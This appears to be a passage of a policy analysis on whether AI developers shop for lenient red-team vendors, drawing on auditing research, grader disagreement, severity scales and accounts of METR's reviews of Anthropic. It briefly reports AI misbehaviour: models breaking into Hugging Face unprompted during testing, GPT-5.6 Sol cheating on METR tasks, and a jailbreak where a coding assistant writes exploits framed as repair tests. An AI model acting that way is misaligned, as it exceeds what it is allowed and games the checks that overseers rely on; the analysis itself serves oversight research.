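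It is also unclear whether competition gives testers more reason to protect their reputations. Baghai and Becker describe two opposing effects. Competition lowers profits, so a tester has less to lose, but it also lets dissatisfied customers go elsewhere. The evidence they review is mixed. Corporate bond ratings became inflated and less precise as competition increased, whereas insurance ratings improved when a new agency challenged a monopoly. They suggest that the difference may be due to who used the ratings, since institutional investors were the main users of the bond ratings, while the insurance ratings were aimed mainly at people buying life insurance.

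Regulators can make lax testing hurt a tester's reputation sooner by checking testers' work before anything goes wrong. The PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, inspects a selection of their audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* finds that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's internal-control audits, the firm later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts did contain errors.

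Without inspections, a tester is blamed for a missed flaw only if it causes visible harm or an outsider notices it, and people then learn who tested the system and decide that a competent tester should have found the flaw. The dam collapse at Brumadinho was impossible to hide, and the name of the auditor, TÜV SÜD, was on the certificate. Prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide and environmental crimes, five of them connected with TÜV SÜD, according to Itabira Online. Yet the prospect of being identified did not stop the firm from signing. A tester who thinks a collapse is very unlikely may give little weight to the blame that would follow.

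Flaws in public AI models probably surface more often than flaws in dams, because anyone with an account can look for them, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5. But so many groups tested that model before launch that it would have been hard to hold any one vendor responsible, and other developers often don't name their testers. Even a named vendor can say that the flaw was outside its contract, that it had only a few days to test, or that the developer has since updated the model, and any of these may be true.

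Flaws in a company's internal tools are less likely to become public, but the buyer will know which vendor missed them. Buyers find vendors largely through personal contacts, and a buyer who wanted a thorough search will warn others. Buyers who wanted a clean report have nothing to complain about, so word of mouth can reward a vendor for being thorough or for being easy to work with, depending on who is talking.

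The earlier example assumed a 50% chance that outsiders would identify the vendor after an incident. If that chance were only 10%, softening a finding would cost the vendor an average of $40,000 instead of $200,000, while reporting it would still cost an average of $300,000.

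## How far does the comparison with auditing hold for AI red teaming?

In both auditing and AI red teaming, the examined company pays the examiner, but the two practices differ in most other respects. The table compares the audit of a US listed company with a typical commissioned red-team test.

| | Audit of a US listed company | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What the report covers | The year's accounts and, at larger companies, the controls behind them | How one version of a system held up against an agreed set of attacks |
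| Shared definition of a bad result | Yes, with room for judgement | No |
| Compulsory? | Yes, every year | Mostly not |
| Who sees the report | Everyone | Whoever the buyer chooses |
| Change of tester | The company must disclose it | Outsiders may never learn who the tester was |
| Who supervises testers | The PCAOB, which inspects audits | No comparable body |
| How often the tested object changes | The accounts of a closed year stay fixed | Sometimes during the test |

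Some of these differences make shopping easier in AI, while others give buyers less reason to shop.

### No agreed definition of failure

An auditor who knowingly gives a clean opinion on controls with a material weakness breaks a written rule, but AI red teaming usually has no such rule for a lenient vendor to break. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, still listed the lack of universally accepted standards among the field's weaknesses, and in January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* found that the criteria for passing a test were often implicit.

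The standards that do exist leave much undefined. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts in AI assurance, the wider work of checking AI systems. Participants thought ISO's general standard for managing AI was so vague that two assessors in the same industry might apply it differently. They also criticised checklists that record whether a company carries out impact assessments but not whether those assessments are good. One participant compared AI with construction, where building codes eventually defined what counts as triple-pane glass.

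Without such definitions, a buyer can pick a vendor whose idea of failure suits it. Even whether an attack worked can depend on who, or what, grades the model's answer. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran attacks from Garak, a popular free scanner, on three models. They had each answer graded both by Garak's own grader, which mostly looks for set words and patterns, and by a language model. The graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The choice of grader could move a reported score by up to 33% in either direction.

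Much of this disagreement came from crude pattern-matching, which can count a refusal as a successful attack. Replacing the scanner's grader in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, as judged by a third model. Competent vendors should therefore disagree less than these two graders did, but they would still disagree. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), two graders gave the same verdict on 78% to 87% of one model's answers. A single grader given the same material twice gave a different verdict about 5% of the time.

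The grader can also change which product looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites tests of one jailbreak on two older Anthropic models. With a rule-based grader, the jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%. A company selling a product built on either model could have found a grader that made its model look safer than the other.

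### Changes that nobody announces

A listed company normally has one auditor at a time. To shop for a more lenient one, it must dismiss that auditor and disclose the change, and investors have reason to be suspicious if this happens late in the year. A buyer of AI red teaming can hire a second vendor without dismissing the first, and usually doesn't have to disclose either.

An AI developer can also find an excuse for another red-team test more easily than a company can for a second audit. The accounts of a closed year are the same whoever audits them, so a company that wants a second opinion would need to explain why. An AI developer may change its model, filters or settings within weeks, and each change is a good reason to test again. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside testers have limited means of checking whether the model has changed.

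### Why a buyer may not need to shop

A listed company can't skip its audit, so if it expects a bad opinion, it has to fix the problem, persuade the auditor or switch to another. Most buyers of AI red teaming can publish nothing, which is easier and cheaper than shopping for a favorable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that even the lightest audit it proposes would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so trying three testers could cost a frontier developer $0.9 million to $1.8 million.

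The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial exception. Its signatories must undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. But signing is voluntary, and as of January 2026 Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed. If more laws, insurers or large customers require a report, companies will find it harder to go without one, and those with something to hide will have more reason to shop for a favorable one.

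Outsiders can also attack a released model, whereas nobody outside a company can re-audit its books. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

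Tests like these make a lenient vendor less useful to the developer of a public model. An outsider may soon expose a flaw that the vendor missed, which increases the harm the developer bears. Readers can also compare the results across models, because FAR.AI tested every model the same way.

But outside testing usually comes after launch, when a clean report may already have won over a customer or regulator. It also can't reach a company's internal tools, and researchers who attack a public product may be violating its terms of use. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says there is often no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. Most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and developers grade the submissions themselves by opaque criteria. Anthropic has opened a public programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5, though the company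 still reviews the submissions.

Finally, many buyers want the vendor to find flaws. In penetration testing, the closest older practice, testers rank weaknesses, show how an attacker could use them and recommend repairs, often over several rounds. Managers get much less from an auditor's going-concern opinion, because they usually already know their company is in trouble.

Fewer AI buyers therefore probably shop for lenient vendors today than the auditing evidence suggests, but a buyer who needed a clean report may be able to get one more easily than an audit client could.

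### Why internal-control opinions are the closer parallel

A going-concern opinion is a forecast about a whole company, and outsiders can often see it coming from losses or missed debt payments. An opinion on internal controls starts from particular defects. For example, an auditor who finds that one employee can both add a new supplier and approve payments to it has to decide how serious that is. A red-team vendor has to make the same kind of decision about a jailbreak. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly compares a developer's published system card to a company's accounts, and the developer's safety measures to internal controls.

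Newton and colleagues explain why the line between a material weakness and a significant deficiency is hard to draw. Unless an error has already occurred, the auditor has to estimate how likely the defect is to let one through and whether that error would matter to a reasonable investor. Earlier research called the task "unstructured, complex, and difficult". The official wording adds to the difficulty, because a fact is material if it would have "significantly" altered the information available to investors, yet a "significant deficiency" is the milder of the two grades.

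A company that fixes a material weakness before its financial year ends can still get a clean opinion. Similarly, an AI developer can fix a flaw before the vendor writes its final report.

Newton and colleagues found that companies in their sample shopped for internal-control opinions but apparently not for going-concern opinions. One reason they suggest is that outsiders can rarely learn about control weaknesses except from the auditor's report, so companies have more to gain by keeping those weaknesses out of it. The same reasoning applies to flaws in AI systems that outsiders cannot test.

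Internal-control opinions also have a poor record as warnings. Between 2005 and 2012, only 22% of US companies' corrections to their annual accounts came after a report of a material weakness. Newton and colleagues' sample included 1,124 company-years in which the accounts were wrong but nobody had disclosed a material weakness. Their test detected shopping in this group, although some of the missing warnings were probably honest mistakes. Auditors have this record even though they have a written definition of a material weakness and a regulator that inspects their work, and red-team vendors have no equivalent of either.

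### One jailbreak, two ratings

Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks is an attempt at a definition. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and the grader adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the grader scores capability gain as zero, stops scoring, and rates the finding informational. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the grader may raise.

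Suppose a vendor is testing a coding assistant that normally refuses to write exploits, which are code that uses a security flaw to break into a program. The assistant complies if the user describes the exploit as a test for a repair. This works for 12 of the 20 known flaws the vendor tries, and five of the exploits run without correction. Anyone can already download working exploits for ten of the 12 flaws. The assistant's exploits for the other two don't run until an expert corrects them.

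One competent vendor might conclude that attackers gain nothing, because they can download ten of the exploits anyway and the other two still need an expert. That vendor would give a capability score of zero and rate the finding as informational, so the buyer would get a clean report.

Another might reason that the two new exploits would each save an expert several hours, even with corrections. That is a small capability gain, so scoring continues. The trick works on several types of flaw and takes one sentence to type, so it scores high on breadth and ease of use. The buyer may therefore have a serious finding.

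The second vendor also has to score ease of discovery, and the draft's criteria for it are ambiguous. A technique gets full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A one-sentence trick that a vendor reports under a confidentiality agreement fits both descriptions.

A buyer who had read the two vendors' earlier reports would know which one to hire, even though neither vendor has hidden anything or searched less thoroughly than the other. A buyer could also argue for a lower rating after the test, and winning the argument about capability gain alone would bring the level down to zero.

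Capability gain also depends on when it is measured. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have been severe if no other tool could find it, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Vendors could also reasonably disagree about which existing tools to count, such as an expensive commercial scanner or a weaker AI model that finds the flaw only with expert help.

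*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a different kind of scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much prohibited content a model produces. It comes from 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of AI vulnerabilities, and its categories include drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. A vendor that took the same approach to hacking would give high scores to the five working exploits, whether or not anyone could download them elsewhere.

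### The data that Lennox's test would need

Lennox's test needs a lot of data because it has to predict the opinion each company would get with and without a change of auditor. Newton and colleagues used 11,846 company-years for their prediction model, including about 500 adverse opinions. They predicted the opinions from each company's size, age, losses, growth, takeovers, recent changes of chief executive and many other factors. Given one company with an adverse opinion and one without, their model would rate the first as riskier about 91% of the time.

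AI red teaming has no comparable dataset. If ten frontier developers each released four models a year and hired one outside vendor for each release, they would produce 40 observations a year, and a sample as large as Newton's would take almost 300 years to collect. There would be about one change of vendor a year if developers switched as rarely as the companies in that sample switched auditors. The many businesses that deploy AI could supply enough cases, but their reports are mostly private.

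To run the test on them, researchers would need:

- a list of every engagement, including those that ended early or produced no report, with the vendor's name, the scope, the budget and the level of access;
- the reason each relationship ended, since a vendor that resigns is not evidence of shopping by the buyer;
- results on a common severity scale, ideally from both the draft and the final report;
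- a record of which version each vendor tested and what changed between tests;
- facts that help predict flaws, such as what data the system can reach, what actions it can take and whether it has failed before;
- later incidents and successful outside attacks, to check whether the stricter vendor was right.

Researchers would also have to adapt the test, which assumes that a company either keeps its auditor or replaces it. AI buyers can use several vendors at once, so they would need to study which vendors a buyer adds and drops, and whose reports it shows to readers.

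A study of vendors would be much easier. Researchers could give several firms the same 100 attack transcripts to rate, much as Erez and colleagues did with automated graders. The differences in their ratings would show how much a buyer could gain by choosing among the firms.

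## Is there evidence that AI developers shop for lenient testers?

Researchers have warned that AI developers will shop for lenient testers, and the terms on which developers hire testers would make this easy, but neither fact shows that any developer has done it. How developers respond to unwelcome results would be better evidence, and the few recorded cases are mixed.

### What the warnings rest on

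Casper and colleagues warn about opinion shopping in one paragraph of an appendix, and support the warning with work on other industries, including credit rating. Their AI example is METR, which had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a voluntary basis. METR had a close relationship with both companies, and the details were not public. The paper does not suggest that either company had passed over a stricter tester, so the example raises a fair question about METR's independence but does not show shopping.

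Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list the same problem in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write safety standards. Developers may pick auditors from a narrow group, and those auditors may have financial reasons to keep quiet about a model's shortcomings or may have no right to publish them. One remedy in the catalogue is to give early access to auditors the developer did not select. The entries are short definitions without cases, and the catalogue doesn't estimate how likely each risk is.

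*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to first-hand testimony. It warns that loose standards would encourage opinion shopping, and that testers may feel pressure to soften their conclusions because they need the developer's goodwill to test its next model. Where published sources are lacking, it relies on the experience of its authors, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research. People in those jobs might well know of a case if there were one, but confidentiality terms might also stop them from describing it. Some of the authors work for organisations that would gain from wider auditing. The paper's actual examples of compromised examiners come from finance, such as Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

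These warnings are not fully independent. Stephen Casper and Ben Bucknall helped write both the 2024 paper on black-box access and *Frontier AI Auditing*, and both works borrow the argument from auditing and credit rating. The argument is good, and research on those industries supports it, but repeating it does not add evidence about AI developers.

### How developers choose and pay testers

By their own account, AI developers make most of the choices about outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum says its members engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and the developer judges when that is. The Forum recommends choosing assessors carefully because their methods vary in quality. This is sensible advice, but a developer that wanted a lenient assessor could give the same reason for its choice. The Forum's report sets no rule against paying more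 for a good result or vetoing publication, and it leaves funding and the sharing of findings for later work.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, assessment organisations are funded by philanthropy and payments from AI companies. In December 2025 several of them, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on the result and requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

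A ban on result-dependent fees removes the most direct incentive for leniency, but a tester may still expect more work after a mild report than after a harsh one. This matters less if the tester has many other clients. In other industries, rules on auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A vendor with equally large clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there are not many frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that the limit for AI may have to be higher. A vendor that also worked for ordinary enterprises would find the limit easier to meet.

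Testers also depend on developers for access, because they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. This would be true even of a non-profit that charged nothing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing windows and limited connections to the model result from this.

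Some testers depend less on developers than others. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote on LessWrong that losing official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. Redwood can therefore be strict without risking its survival. But it still needs a developer's permission to see anything private, and a developer looking for leniency would have no reason to grant that permission.

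Buck also describes a tension between getting access and producing results that readers can compare. Developers take a bigger risk by sharing private information with a tester that plans to rank them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four took part. By Buck's account, METR deliberately made it very hard to compare them. That may have been a reasonable concession for access to four companies at once, but comparison is one of the few ways readers can notice that a tester is going easy on a particular developer.

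A tester who assumes the worst about a company that refuses access may lose credibility. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices. It initially gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. But if the tester makes a best guess instead, a company with bad security gets a better rating by saying nothing.

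### Many private tests, one public score

The closest documented parallel to report shopping comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that let companies test several private versions of a model and publish the score of one. Cohere, whose staff co-wrote the study of this practice, discovered it by accident. In November 2024 it asked the organisers why its model seemed to appear less often than competitors' models, and in the discussions that followed it learned that some companies were testing many versions in private.

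Singh and colleagues then collected about 5,800 of the site's match-ups between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. Besides the 27 versions on the main leaderboard, Meta had 16 on a separate one for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and the start-up Reka had one. Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could do this.

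Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the study. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and said that any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

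The two sides also disagreed about how much a company gains. The study's figures are inconsistent. Testing ten simulated versions raises the best score by about 100 points in one passage, while testing 20 raises it by about 50 in another. Arena replied that the size of the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. A technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the same case with a simulation of identical entries.

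The two sides' evidence is easier to reconcile than their dispute suggests. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. If those are ordinary 95% margins, a developer that entered 27 identical copies could expect the best one to score about 21 points too high by chance. Arena's lower figure is plausible for scores based on more votes, because those scores are less noisy.

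Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which reduces the effect of luck on its score. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, 2,000 fresh votes should bring the error down to about 7. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. A red-team report describes one version at one time, and normally no later step corrects for a flaw the vendor happened to miss.

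Most of Meta's 27 versions probably differed, so choosing among them could also have produced a better model. Arena sees this as a benefit, because a good leaderboard should help developers find their best version. It also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that Arena's response missed the most interesting point. He argued that a company that can enter dozens of versions and keep the weaker scores private has an incentive to game the leaderboard, and that the public loses useful information about how well the company is doing.

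Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score and limit how many private versions each company can test at once, for example to three. Arena offered clearer rules and the provisional labels in response, but did not commit to publishing the scores of unreleased versions.

Singh and colleagues never saw the final scores of other companies' private versions, so they could not check whether Meta released the one that scored highest. They did show that Meta ran many tests and could keep most of the results private. Meta did not pick a lenient tester, since the same public voted on all its versions. The case is therefore good evidence that a large developer will test repeatedly when it can hide the weaker scores, but it provides little evidence about whether it would drop a strict red-team vendor.

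### Harsh reviews that reached the public

Anthropic's dealings with METR are the best-documented case of a developer receiving unwelcome findings. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. In May, METR (2026) published both versions, with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers could therefore check whether METR had softened its review, which they can't do when a vendor and a buyer settle the wording in private.

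The next published review was also critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

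Under the terms of that review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

Anthropic has since given METR more access and given up some of its control. On October 15, 2026, five days before that review appeared, it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. It gave them company hardware and workspace, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The October review was done under the older terms.

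Anthropic kept the right to redact, and used it heavily in the first major assessment that followed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

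METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that these terms still left room for disagreement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give the company an early warning.

Buck calls this way of working "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. The assessor sees private facts and publishes a conclusion based on them. This protects real trade secrets, but readers can't check the facts and have to trust the assessor's judgement. If the assessor had been lenient, the published conclusion might look much the same.

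### How much do these reviews count against shopping?

Anthropic gave METR far more access a few months after the critical review in May. A developer shopping for leniency should have moved away from METR. Anthropic's decision is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that developers drop critical testers, at least for Anthropic and METR.

This is limited evidence, because by October Anthropic would have drawn attention by leaving METR. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and had named METR as an example. A company that has made such a promise in public has more to lose by breaking it than a buyer has by dropping a little-known vendor.

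METR's criticisms may also have done Anthropic little harm. In both autumn reviews, METR criticised the reasoning and evidence but agreed that the risk had been low, and it did not conclude that the company should withdraw a model. In the earlier payoff model, the finding cost *F* was probably small. A better test would be how a developer treats an outside tester whose finding would delay an important launch.

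SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR could not be such a check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The article appeared in September, before the autumn reviews, which suggest that close ties did not prevent METR from criticising Anthropic in public. The reviews don't answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

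Published reviews also cannot show how often developers veto them. The October review shows that Anthropic allowed one critical document to be published, but outsiders would not know about a vetoed review unless the tester had a right to reveal that it existed.

Developers have occasionally invited testers who had little reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems. A competitor gains more from finding a flaw than a hired vendor does, so neither company chose an obviously lenient tester. But each company knew the other would also report on its models, which may have encouraged both to show restraint.

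### Why silence is weak evidence

None of these works documents a case in which an AI developer dismissed a red-team vendor because of its findings, so the charge that developers shop for lenient vendors is unproven. But there are good reasons to think such cases usually wouldn't become public, so the lack of a known case is not reassuring.

Most testing consists of separate engagements, so a developer can switch vendors for its next model without dismissing anyone. The first vendor may never learn why, since the developer could have wanted a lower price, different skills or a faster test. If the vendor suspects that its findings were the reason, its contract may forbid it to describe them. Other developers may also not want to hire a firm that complains in public about a former client.

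Outsiders can't easily tell when a developer changes testers, because contracts are private and some developers don't name their testers. Even in US auditing, where companies must disclose a change of auditor, researchers found signs of shopping only by comparing thousands of companies.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that developers don't shop for lenient testers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there have been ten cases or none, and that each case would have a 5% chance of becoming public. If there had been ten, the chance that none became public would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Hearing of no cases should then reduce the probability that the ten happened from 50% to about 37%. If each case instead had a 50% chance of becoming public, that probability would fall to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but confidential contracts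 make the 5% figure much more realistic for AI testing than the 50% figure.

A lawsuit may be the most likely way for a case of report shopping to become public. A court can order a developer to hand over contracts, draft reports and internal messages that a vendor has no right to publish. Those documents would show what the vendor found and why the developer stopped hiring it.

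## Which buyers are most exposed?

The most exposed buyers have a high finding cost (*F*), low borne harm (*B*) and a reader waiting for the report. Companies that need a report to satisfy a rule or a customer often fit this description. Developers about to launch a model also face high finding costs, but a public failure can hurt them badly. Organisations that would lose their own money to an undetected flaw have the least reason to want leniency.

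The ranking depends on the system as much as on the company. Suppose a bank uses one AI system to catch fraudulent payments and another to screen job applicants. Each has a serious flaw that would cost the bank $1 million to deal with if a vendor reported it. The flaw in the fraud system would let thieves take $5 million on average, and the bank would absorb $4 million of that. The flaw in the screening tool would cost wrongly rejected applicants $5 million in wages, but few of them would ever learn why they were rejected, and the bank would expect to pay only $200,000 in settlements. *B* therefore exceeds *F* by $3 million for the fraud system but is $800,000 less than *F* for the screening tool. If the bank cared only about money, it would want a strict vendor for the fraud system and a lenient one for the screening tool.

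### How long outside testers get before a launch

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which retells the same report, contrasts the shorter testing time with the six months testers had for GPT-4 in 2023.

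Developers and testers have also published some of the times themselves. They are collected by miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model researched and a person spot-checked. These are the entries from 2025 and 2026 that give a tester and a length of time:

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
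| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
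| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers don't disclose testing times, so this sample may not be typical. Testing times in it don't decline steadily, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that testers had only days for o3, but METR had two or three weeks. Both accounts could be true if some testers got more time than others.

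These times are short by the industry's own standards, though. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the AI Evaluator Forum's standard gives a similar figure for substantially new systems. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close, as METR got access four weeks before launch.

Frequent releases make it harder to give outside testers 20 working days with each model. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026. Testing each for 20 working days would take 16 weeks in total, so on average more than two tests would have to run at once. Google could have started early and run tests in parallel, so the pace of its releases doesn't show that it cut the tests short. But a vendor with one team of specialists could not have tested all four models for that long.

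Developers have mostly left themselves free to decide how much outside testing to do. In the safety frameworks quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A developer in a hurry could skip an outside test without breaking any of these promises. The paper also notes that third-party evaluation now appears in the EU code and in an Illinois law, SB 315, so some frontier developers may increasingly need reports for compliance.

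### The cost of a public failure

A public failure raises *B*. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being directed to, while OpenAI was testing the models' safety. A month earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 for 18 days after Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards. Such a withdrawal is a large loss for a company that competes on launch dates, and it could easily cost more than another week of testing.

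The Hugging Face breach also suggests that a flaw can do damage before launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, developers need to know about such flaws well before they have a product to sell, which is another reason to hire strict testers.

Some people in the industry seem to want harder tests. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that his company had received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone tested a model. This suggests that tests can also be weak because strict ones are expensive.

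### Haste or a wish for leniency?

A developer that would benefit from a finding can still cut a test short, because every extra day of testing delays its launch whether or not the vendor finds anything.

Suppose half of models have a serious flaw, and a vendor finds 80% of such flaws in 20 working days. Each day, the vendor has the same chance of finding a flaw it hasn't yet found. The developer would lose $10 million more from an unreported flaw than from a reported one, so it doesn't want a lenient vendor, and it sets the length of the test in advance. If each day of delay costs $100,000, the developer should schedule 17 days of testing. If each day costs $250,000, it should schedule only six, in which the vendor would find 38% of flaws. At $400,000 a day, even one day of testing isn't worth the delay.

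From outside, a developer that is only in a hurry looks the same as one that hopes the vendor will find nothing. For readers, a report based on six days of testing is equally weak whatever the motive. The motive does help predict what the developer will do next. A developer that is only in a hurry should welcome a test that doesn't delay the launch, while one that wants leniency should resist it.

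Testing during training is a rough way to tell them apart, because it can begin months before launch. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Sam Altman also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the resulting pilot appeared much more restrictive. Anthropic went further that autumn by letting six METR staff work with its internal systems.

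On this test, haste explains Anthropic's short testing times better than a wish for leniency does, while OpenAI's behaviour fits either explanation. Both conclusions are uncertain. Early access can expose trade secrets, so a developer might restrict it even if it isn't worried about what the testers will find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 paper, adds that longer evaluations require more oversight from the developer and risk a delay.

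OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly kept new models from the UK AI Security Institute. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute is a strict tester, as its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed. A developer might withhold a model from it to avoid bad news, but also because of a tight schedule or security concerns. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies were expanding their work with other outside evaluators that same month.

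Testers can refuse to turn a rushed test into a clean report. Apollo Research got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and the model launched on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take too long, so it declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic said so in the system card. A company trying to collect clean reports would have had little reason to publish this. Still, Anthropic launched the model without Apollo's assessment, so a developer in a hurry may not need a lenient vendor if it can launch without the tester's report.

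Some test results would stay ambiguous even with more testing time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 11 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, or more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published both figures and said that neither was a robust measurement. A tester anxious to please the developer could have published only the figure that suited it.

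### What New York employers did with their bias audits

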